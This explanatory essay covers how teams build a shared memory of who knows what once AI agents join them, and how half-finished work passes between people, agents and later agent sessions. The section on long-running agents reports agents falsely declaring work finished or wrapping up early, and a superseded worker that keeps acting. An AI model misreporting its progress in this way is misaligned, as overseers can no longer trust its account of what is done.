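Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, compares people who remember together with computers in a network. Both need three processes:

- directory updating, or learning who knows what
- information allocation, or giving new information to the member whose area it belongs to
- retrieval coordination, or using the directory to plan how to find something

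Suppose a customer sends the launch team a letter threatening a legal claim. The support manager passes it to the lawyer without studying it, which is allocation. When the product lead asks about the letter a week later, the manager says "ask the lawyer", which is retrieval. The lead now knows that the lawyer is handling the claim, which adds an entry to the lead's directory.

A shared mental model helps because members understand the same things in compatible ways. In a transactive memory system, members gain by knowing different things, since nobody has to learn both contract law and payment software. They still need a shared directory of who knows and handles what. If the support manager thinks the lawyer is handling a letter and the lawyer thinks the manager is, nobody will answer it.

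People often build these directories without discussing them. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) had dating couples and pairs of strangers memorise information. Couples remembered more than strangers when no one assigned them topics, but less when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember. The assignments apparently interfered with the way the couples already divided what to remember. Giving an agent responsibility for some of a team's knowledge could disturb an existing arrangement in the same way.

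### Learning to build radios together

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, with the group-trained people in their original groups and the others in new ones. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

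They also knew one another better, which could have helped in other ways. The researchers therefore studied videotapes for signs of transactive memory, such as members remembering different parts of the procedure, and concluded that it accounted for most of the benefit. In later experiments, people who trained in one group and then worked in another kept their skills but lost the advantage, because their knowledge of who was good at what no longer applied.

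Critics of the theory have pointed out that a group can remember more than an individual can simply because it has more members. A reanalysis of several studies found that groups had not pooled their members' knowledge successfully. The objection about group size is weaker against the radio experiment, which compared groups of three with other groups of three.

### Specialization, credibility and coordination

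In 2003 the management researcher Kyle Lewis published a questionnaire to measure transactive memory in working teams. Members rate 15 statements, five each on specialization (members know different things), credibility (they trust one another's knowledge) and coordination (they combine it smoothly). All three change when a member is an agent.

A team can roughly infer what a lawyer knows from the job title, but it can infer very little about expertise from the label "agent". An agent may draft a contract well and miscount the customers in a spreadsheet, so people have to learn its strengths and weaknesses task by task. Ju (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found that when people made advertisements with either a human or an AI partner, teams with AI produced better text, while human teams produced better images.

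What team members learn about an agent's abilities can become wrong when the developer updates the model. A newer model can be worse at some tasks, as GPT-6.1 Astra was at reporting its own actions. The support manager may keep counting customers by hand after the agent has improved at spreadsheets or, more dangerously, keep trusting its totals after it has gotten worse.

Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, propose judging a team's directory of who knows what partly by its accuracy and by how far members share it. An update to the agent's model can reduce both accuracy and sharing. An engineer might read the release notes and change how they use the agent, while a lawyer on the same team doesn't know anything has changed. One simple precaution is to keep a few old tasks with known answers, rerun them after each update and post the results where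 everyone will see them.

Credibility is also less straightforward. In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work. The interviewees readily trusted it to improve text whose content they already understood, but checked any facts that were new to them. One said that a supervisor's word was enough because the supervisor was "much, much smarter". Meske and colleagues suggest that people's directories now include "trust markers", so that an entry might read "knows contract law, but check the citations". In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) use weaker models to help students learn to judge an AI partner's credibility.

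Coordination suffers most if the agent has no record of what its colleagues know. Meske's interviewees described AI as passive, whereas a human colleague who knows their expertise may come to them with a question. The AI picked up some of what they knew during a chat but lost it when they started a new one. "So it's always like a restart," one said. Lindley and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in research on explainable AI, which helps people learn about a system that often keeps no model of them.

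Persistent memory can hold a directory of colleagues. An agent whose notes include "the lawyer approves wording" can take a question about wording to the lawyer. If the lawyer moves to another job, that entry has to change.

### A decision that everyone left to the agent

On the 6th, the day after the wrong email, the four people on the launch team gather around one screen to write an apology with the agent. They decide that support staff may offer a free month to any customer who complains, but they don't want to advertise it. The support manager types, "Don't put this in the email, but anyone who complains can have a free month." The agent replies, "Understood, I'll remember that." It leaves the offer out of the email, but the session ends without the agent saving anything to persistent memory.

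Each person now remembers that the agent knows the rule about complaints. The engineer, who usually takes notes, sees no need to this time.

On the 20th a customer complains, and the support manager opens a new session and asks the agent what the team agreed to offer. The agent searches the project folder, finds the standard terms and answers that customers get no compensation for delays. The manager remembers something more generous and asks the product lead, who thinks it was a discount and suggests asking the agent.

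| Process | What the people believed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | They had given the rule to the agent | It was in one session's context window and nowhere else |
| Directory updating | "The agent knows" | All four recorded this, and all four were wrong |
| Retrieval | The agent would produce the rule | It produced the standard terms, with no sign that anything was missing |

The team lost the rule because everyone trusted an untested directory entry, not because the facts were out of date or the agent had overlooked a file. If they had all known that the agent would forget, the engineer would probably have written the rule down.

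In *Cognitive Interdependence and Convergent Expectations in Transactive Memory*, Hollingshead (2001) found experimental evidence that people divide up remembering this way. Partners' memories differed most when the partners had different expertise and an incentive to remember different things. Her experiment involved human partners, but someone who expects an agent to keep all the decisions has a similar reason not to learn them. The support manager could have tested the entry on the 6th by asking about the offer in a new session.

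### Intensive care teams and a ventilator

Rubin (2025) notes in *Teamwork makes the dream work* that human teams clearly benefit from transactive memory, but that it's uncertain whether teams with AI can develop it. The most detailed observations come from Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023). In *Human-AI teaming*, they filmed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four as they diagnosed and treated a simulated patient. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusted itself to the patient's breathing. All the participants had used it for at least six months, but no team had worked together before.

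In the videos, an observer coded 9,850 events, such as asking a colleague for information, looking through the ventilator's data, suggesting a diagnosis or voicing a doubt. The researchers then calculated whether one kind of event directly followed another more or less often than chance would predict. In the table, a score above 1.96 means significantly more often, and a score below −1.96 means significantly less often.

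| What happened, and what came next | 22 higher-performing teams | 23 lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then suggested a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then suggested a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams differed in what they did after consulting the ventilator, but they didn't consult it significantly more often. This suggests that access to information from a machine helps only if people use it to question what the team is doing. Bienefeld and colleagues think people may find it easier to voice a doubt based on a machine's data than one based on a colleague's word.

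These results don't show that consulting the ventilator improved care, since better clinicians may have made better use of the data. A score that is significant in only one half of the teams also doesn't prove that the halves differ. The negative scores for colleagues may arise partly because a question to a colleague often leads to an answer or another question before anyone suggests a diagnosis.

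The ventilator is also easier to include in a directory than a language model is, because it does one job and developers of certified medical devices currently freeze their algorithms before clinical use. A nurse who learned last year what the ventilator can do is therefore probably still right.

### What the newer studies measured

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of generative AI with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. In the launch team, the engineer could likewise use the agent to draft a reasonable customer plan without asking the support manager. That would save them a conversation, but they might also miss a chance to learn what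 the other knows.

In *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, Han and Ren (2025) gave AI to both members, one member or neither in each of 60 two-person teams. Teams in which only one member had AI produced the best work and finished fastest. Questions were also more one-sided in these teams, and this pattern was associated with faster work. Perhaps it was obvious whom to ask, but Han and Ren didn't measure transactive memory.

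Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging pattern in *When AI Joins the Team!*, a survey of 152 software professionals who used AI tools. Those who reported more discerning use of AI also reported consulting colleagues more about their expertise, and those who consulted more reported fewer problems such as fragmented knowledge. In Wegner's theory, such consultations keep the directory up to date. But the survey can't show that AI use led to more consultation, because people who like to consult others may consult both colleagues and AI.

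| Study | Evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bienefeld and colleagues | Filmed behaviour and clinical performance | Retrieval, but not what members knew about one another |
| Ju | Messages and the quality of advertisements | Communication and results |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Proposals from a randomised trial | Results, and how expertise showed in them |
| Han and Ren | Messages, differences in members' thinking, quality and time | Communication and results |
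| Annunziata and colleagues | Questionnaire | Perceptions of specialization and coordination |
| Meske and colleagues | Interviews | Perceptions of all three parts |

None of them measured the whole system. To do that, researchers would have to test what each member knows, ask every member who knows what, compare the answers and then watch the team use its directory. Researchers have come closer with long-standing human groups, which performed better when members agreed about who knew what and were right.

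Questionnaires are still more common. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes one by Akgun and Toker that adapts Lewis's three parts to a person's partnership with generative AI and adds the AI's perceived ability to think and remember. The launch team would have rated its agent's memory highly on the 6th.

### Better access or lost knowledge?

One argument for using an agent as the team's directory is that people are bad at maintaining one by hand. *Hivemind* (2026) cites research in which a directory of experts becomes outdated and people quietly stop using it. The paper proposes AI systems that record decisions, the reasons for them and lessons from failures as people work, so nobody has to enter these separately.

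In *The Catalyst Effect*, Mell, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2013) compared teams in which one person knew very well who knew what with teams in which everyone knew this moderately well. The teams with one well-informed person did better, especially when members had to combine information that only some of them held. An agent that reads every channel could take that role, but the well-informed member in the experiment was a person, who could start a discussion without being asked. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (2026) warns that an AI may never share information it holds if people don't know to ask for it.

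An agent's directory can also be wrong. If it infers expertise from messages, it may list the person who writes most about payments as the expert, even if that person is a support manager passing on complaints. Memory systems for group conversations already have trouble connecting facts with the people they came from.

The opposing worry is that people stop learning who knows what once they can ask the agent. Wegner helped start this debate. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found that people who could rely on a computer to keep information tended to remember where to find it rather than the information itself. In Bloom's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, Wegner describes this as remembering "a different range of things". That works as long as the source remains available. If every entry in a team's directory is "ask the agent", the team loses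 the whole directory when the agent fails or the company replaces it.

Meske and colleagues cite two findings about people's knowledge. Fügener and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge that only humans contributed. Yan and colleagues (2024) reported that the quality of people's work fell when they lost access to generative AI. Neither finding shows that people forgot which colleague to ask.

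In *AI-human learning systems* (2025), Anderson, Figge and Lewis, who developed the questionnaire, simulated how individual, collective and AI knowledge affect one another in teams over five years. The simulation drew on earlier work with software teams. According to the McCombs School of Business, AI at first raised the simulated teams' productivity to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was three times the starting level. The simulated workers became so specialised that they talked less about the joint task. After five weeks, the teams were losing collective knowledge faster than they gained it.

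Those figures are simulated and depend on the model's assumptions. Even at the end, the simulated teams were more productive than when they started. The simulation shows how both positions could be right if access improves in the first months and shared knowledge is lost later. Most experiments with AI are too short to detect this pattern. In Annunziata's survey, more discerning AI users reported consulting colleagues more, which is evidence against an inevitable decline, but the survey is only one set of self-reports.

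The way an agent answers could affect whether people learn who knows what. If the support manager asks about a legal threat and the agent gives only a summary, the manager learns to ask the agent again. If it adds "The lawyer is handling this and spoke to the customer on Monday", the manager also learns whom to ask when the agent is unavailable. The agent could also suggest talking to a colleague when a question needs judgement as well as a fact. These conversations take time, so they are most worthwhile for knowledge that the team would struggle to recover, such as why the engineer built the payment system the way they did.

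## How can half-finished work pass between people and agents?

If the launch team's engineer leaves on the 12th, whoever takes over the payment system will have the code but may never learn why the engineer built it that way. Lindley and colleagues saw the same problem when agents' work was handed over without the reasons behind it.

A handoff is meant to transfer both information about unfinished work and responsibility for it, but either can be left out. The support manager could tell the product lead everything about the customer email without either of them saying who will check it on the 5th. Or the manager could say "it's yours now" and forget to mention that the email is already in a queue.

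| Direction | Example in the launch team | What the receiver may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | The support manager asks the agent to write and send an email | Why it should go on the 5th, and who can change the launch date |
| Agent to person | The agent half-finishes a help page and leaves the rest to the support manager | Which facts it checked and which it guessed |
| Agent to a later session of itself | One session emails half the customers, and the next continues | Who has already had the email |
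| Person to person, through an agent's work | A new engineer takes over code that the old one had an agent write | Why the code works as it does, which the old engineer may never have known |

An agent may keep working on a task after responsibility for it has passed to another. Jarmak describes a worker program that is never notified that a replacement has taken over its authority, so both act on the same task. The remedy is to number each period of ownership and have the system they are changing reject any action with an old number. If the launch team replaced its agent on the 4th, the email tool would then reject anything the old agent tried to send.

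### How hospitals hand over patients

Doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and researchers have tested these handoffs far more thoroughly than any that involve agents. The night shift is especially risky. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the night doctor has more patients, doesn't know most of them and gets less supervision. Amy Starmer and colleagues developed I-PASS as a format for the conversation between the outgoing and incoming doctors.

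| Part | What it covers in a hospital | The equivalent for the launch email |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | How sick the patient is | It goes to every customer and nobody can recall it |
| **P**atient summary | What led to the admission, what has happened since, and the plan | Who asked for it, what it says and when it will go out |
| **A**ction list | What the incoming doctor has to do | Confirm the date |
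| **S**ituation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If the date has moved, hold the email |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions | The new owner says what will go out and when |

The last part, the synthesis, turns a briefing into a grounded exchange. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the first four parts are a presentation and the synthesis is the acceptance. If the incoming doctor has misunderstood the plan, the synthesis reveals the mistake while the outgoing doctor is still there to correct it.

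In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that introduced I-PASS for doctors in training. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events, meaning avoidable harm to patients, fell by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. The study compared error rates before and after the change, so it can't rule out the effect of other improvements over the same period. The hospitals also introduced the format as part of a wider programme, so the result doesn't show how much the synthesis contributed.

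Later work suggests that it is easier to improve handoffs than to show that patients benefit. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of the nine elements tracked were notably better, but readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots had not changed significantly. Those outcomes have many other causes, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Hospitals also struggle to keep people using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

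Compliance should be easier with agents because software can make them fill in every field. The synthesis, in which the receiver restates the handoff, is harder to carry over from medicine because an agent's restatement is weaker evidence of understanding than a doctor's. When an agent hands work to a person, the person should give the restatement, but most software lets them start without doing so. Doctors also share years of training and hand over similar cases every night, whereas an office handoff might concern a contract one day and a database the next.

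### How an agent hands work to its next session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes what went wrong when Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, had to build a large web application over many sessions from a one-line request. The agent tended to attempt too much at once and run out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written, unexplained code, had to guess what had happened, and spent a long time getting the application to work again. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that many features existed, and declare the whole job done. Agents also tell people that work is finished when it isn't, but here the agent misjudged work it had inherited.

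Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare the project for later ones. The first session wrote a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and started a progress file. It also saved a first version in Git, software that keeps a history of every change, and wrote a script that starts the application and checks that it works. Each later session reads the progress file and the history, makes a limited amount of progress, and leaves the code tidy enough for another developer to start something new. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026), considers this structure the breakthrough, including the script that gives every session a working application to start from. Checking the application at the start also shows which faults were there before the session began.

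A progress file also needs to record what didn't work. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Claude over several days to write software that models light left over from the Big Bang. The file held the current status, completed tasks, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons for each failure. Without a record of the failures, later sessions would repeat them. One sample entry names a numerical method that didn't suit the equations and the method that replaced it. Mishra-Sharma, who was not an expert in this area, also learned a surprising amount of physics by following the project's saved versions.

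These procedures can become outdated as models change. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early when it seemed to be running out of context. Summarising the conversation didn't stop this, so the developers cleared the context and gave a fresh agent a structured handoff. The later Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so they dropped the resets.

In the same project, two agents agreed on what "done" would mean before one of them wrote any code. The agent doing the work proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the agent checking it reviewed the proposal until they agreed. They settled on 27 criteria for one part of a game editor. A person handing work to an agent could ask for the same. If the launch agent had proposed "done means every customer has an email with the correct launch date", the support manager could have asked how it would know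 which date was correct.

### What a shorter history loses

Nobody can be sure which details the next session will need, so shortening a history always carries some risk. Salle and colleagues studied summaries that left out users' rules despite an instruction in the prompt to keep them. When the researchers removed an agent's earlier reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing scientific papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and it fell just as far when a smaller model wrote the summaries. Neither change hurt Claude Opus 4.6, so a method that works with one model may not work with another.

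A full record of earlier work can help an agent pick up a task, but the agent still has to realise that it is missing something and look for it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log kept outside the context window, which an agent can use to reread earlier events before it acts or to resume from the last one after a crash. Salle and colleagues, however, found no benefit from saving the whole history to a file and telling the agent where it was. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, scoring 0.24 instead of 0.38.

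In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 software repairs, at up to three points in each, and had other agents take over. Every successor received the original task and the files as they stood. Some also received a record of the earlier work, which was either the full log, a free-form summary or a structured note. The structured note listed the changed files, the test results, what was still uncertain, what to verify and what might need undoing.

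| What the successor received besides the task and files | Median length of its first prompt | Change in median number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,200 characters | Baseline |
| Full log | 87,000 characters | 57–59% fewer |
| Free-form summary | 9,800 characters | 30–46% fewer |
| Structured note | 10,000 characters | 20–44% fewer |

The ranges cover three successor models. Notes saved a lot of effort but significantly raised the share of solved tasks for only one of the three models, while the full log did so for all three. Successors without any record needed the most steps when the first agent had seen a test fail and begun to respond. The files showed that the code had changed, but not which test had failed or why the agent had changed it.

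Notes with fixed fields didn't make agents work faster than free-form summaries did, but KC and Budathoki prefer them because they are easier to inspect and reuse. Notes can mislead, and one model solved slightly fewer of the unfinished tasks with notes than without. The agents that took over the work were all fairly small open models, which may need more help than the strongest agents.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models on 739 invented tasks in which the model taking over had to respect earlier decisions, take in new facts and avoid repeating finished work. It received either the most recent part of the conversation, a structured record of the same length, or the full history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 45% of tasks with the recent conversation, 52% with the structured record and 58% with the full history. All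 six models did best with the full history, so a structured record is useful when space is limited but still leaves out useful information.

Repeating work can do more damage than forgetting to do it. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If it stops after paying, its successor should send the receipt without paying again. A handoff note therefore has to separate finished steps from open ones. If a session stops after emailing half the launch team's customers, a note that says only "send the launch email" could lead the next session to email those customers twice.

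### When a person takes over code an agent wrote

In all those experiments, agents received the work. The evidence on people who take over an agent's work comes mainly from programming.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) is the most direct test. Developers working without AI extended code written by strangers, some of whom had used AI assistants. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real effect in either direction. Still, it found no sign that AI-assisted code takes much longer for someone else to extend.

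People seem to understand code less well when they haven't written it themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small task alone and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in the results and asked each person to find them. On average, participants worked 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more errors. Generating code with the model was much faster than writing it, though, so they may still have saved time overall. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

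Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger gap with a coding agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. The agent's users started from better code but did little better than the others, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start.

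Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a colleague taking over the work can't assume that the owner of good code can explain it. If the launch team's engineer had accepted an agent's changes without reading them, the team might not have learned the reasons for them even from a long conversation before the engineer left.

A new owner can also use an agent, but this mainly saves time. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), the coding assistant GitHub Copilot cut the time people took on a task in unfamiliar code from about 21 minutes to 11, without improving their understanding of the code. One participant described writing code without having to think about what the rest of the project did. Someone who always has an agent available may accept a limited understanding of the code, but they will find it hard to judge whether the agent is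 right.

These experiments used older models and mostly small tasks, so they may understate the problem when an agent has worked alone for a day.

### Taking over at short notice

People in those studies had time to read before they acted. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't, and if they haven't been following the work, they start with little idea of what is going on.

Researchers have studied the problem in cars that drive themselves part of the time. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), people worked on a visual search task until a sound and a countdown told them to take control. They had 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving, while an eye tracker and a headset that records brain activity monitored their awareness. A driver can look up and see the road, but somebody who takes over from an office agent sees only a conversation or a folder. After a "please take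 over" alert, they still have nearly everything to find out.

In customer service, the timing of a human takeover seems to matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where staff could take over customers' chats from an AI agent.

| Why a person took over | What happened |
|---|---|
| The question was beyond the agent's abilities | Customers' ratings and repeat contacts were statistically indistinguishable from those in chats that people handled from the start |
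| Software detected that the customer was frustrated or sceptical | Chats took longer, and service was worse on both objective measures and ratings |
| A member of staff chose to step in before the software raised an alert | Staff resolved problems effectively and partly reversed the customer's frustration |

These groups probably involved different problems, and frustrated customers may have had the hardest ones, so the comparison can't prove that stepping in earlier would have improved the bad chats. But it suggests that an agent should hand off a question as soon as it reaches its limits, before a failed attempt gives the person a second problem to solve.

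Much office work can also be paused, unlike driving on a motorway. If the launch agent holds the email before it asks for help, the product lead can read the notes properly instead of taking over in a hurry.

### A handoff note for the launch email

Suppose the support manager goes on leave late on the 3rd, before reading the meeting notes, and hands the customer email to the product lead. The agent drafts this note and the manager completes it:

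```
Handoff: customer launch email
From: support manager   To: product lead   3rd, 5 p.m.

State: Written and queued, but on hold. Nothing has gone out.
  It tells all customers that we launch on the 10th.
Reasons: Customers plan around the date. Sending on the 5th
  spreads their questions over several days.
Rejected: Sending on the 9th. Every question would arrive at
  launch.
Open doubts: The 10th comes from my original request. Nobody
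  has confirmed it since. The lawyer approved the wording, not
  the timing.
Next step: Confirm the date, then release the email on the 5th.
  If the date has moved, correct the email and tell the lawyer.
Owner: You, once you have answered the question below. Until
  then, me.
Question: What date should customers read, and how do you know
  it is still right?
```

Neither the manager nor the agent knows about the 17th, but the mistake would probably still come to light because the product lead was at the meeting and would have to contradict the note to answer its question. The lead has to say how they know, so copying "the 10th" from the line above isn't a complete answer, whereas "Is everything OK?" would invite a quick yes. If the lead doesn't reply, that doesn't count as acceptance, so the email stays on hold and the manager still owns it.

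The agent can fill in the state of the work from its records, but the manager has to supply the reasons and the rejected option, because the original request gave neither. Knowing the reasons, the lead can also see that if the launch date changes, the sending date may need to change too, because an email on the 5th about a launch on the 17th would spread customers' questions over nearly two weeks.

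The note has about 130 words, so it takes less than a minute to read. Suppose the manager spends five minutes writing it, and the lead spends three minutes reading, checking and replying. If the team would lose 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, to a wrong email, the note is worth writing as long as it prevents at least one such email in every 150 handoffs.

Writing a full note for every small task would waste time. In the experiment behind *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), people played a game with several tasks under way at once. After 10 minutes, the researchers interrupted them and gave them 5 minutes to write a report so someone else could finish. At that ratio, office workers would spend a third of their time on handoffs. For a help page with two paragraphs left to write, the state, the next step and the owner's name are enough. The reasons, the doubts and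 the question are worth adding when the receiver could do something irreversible.
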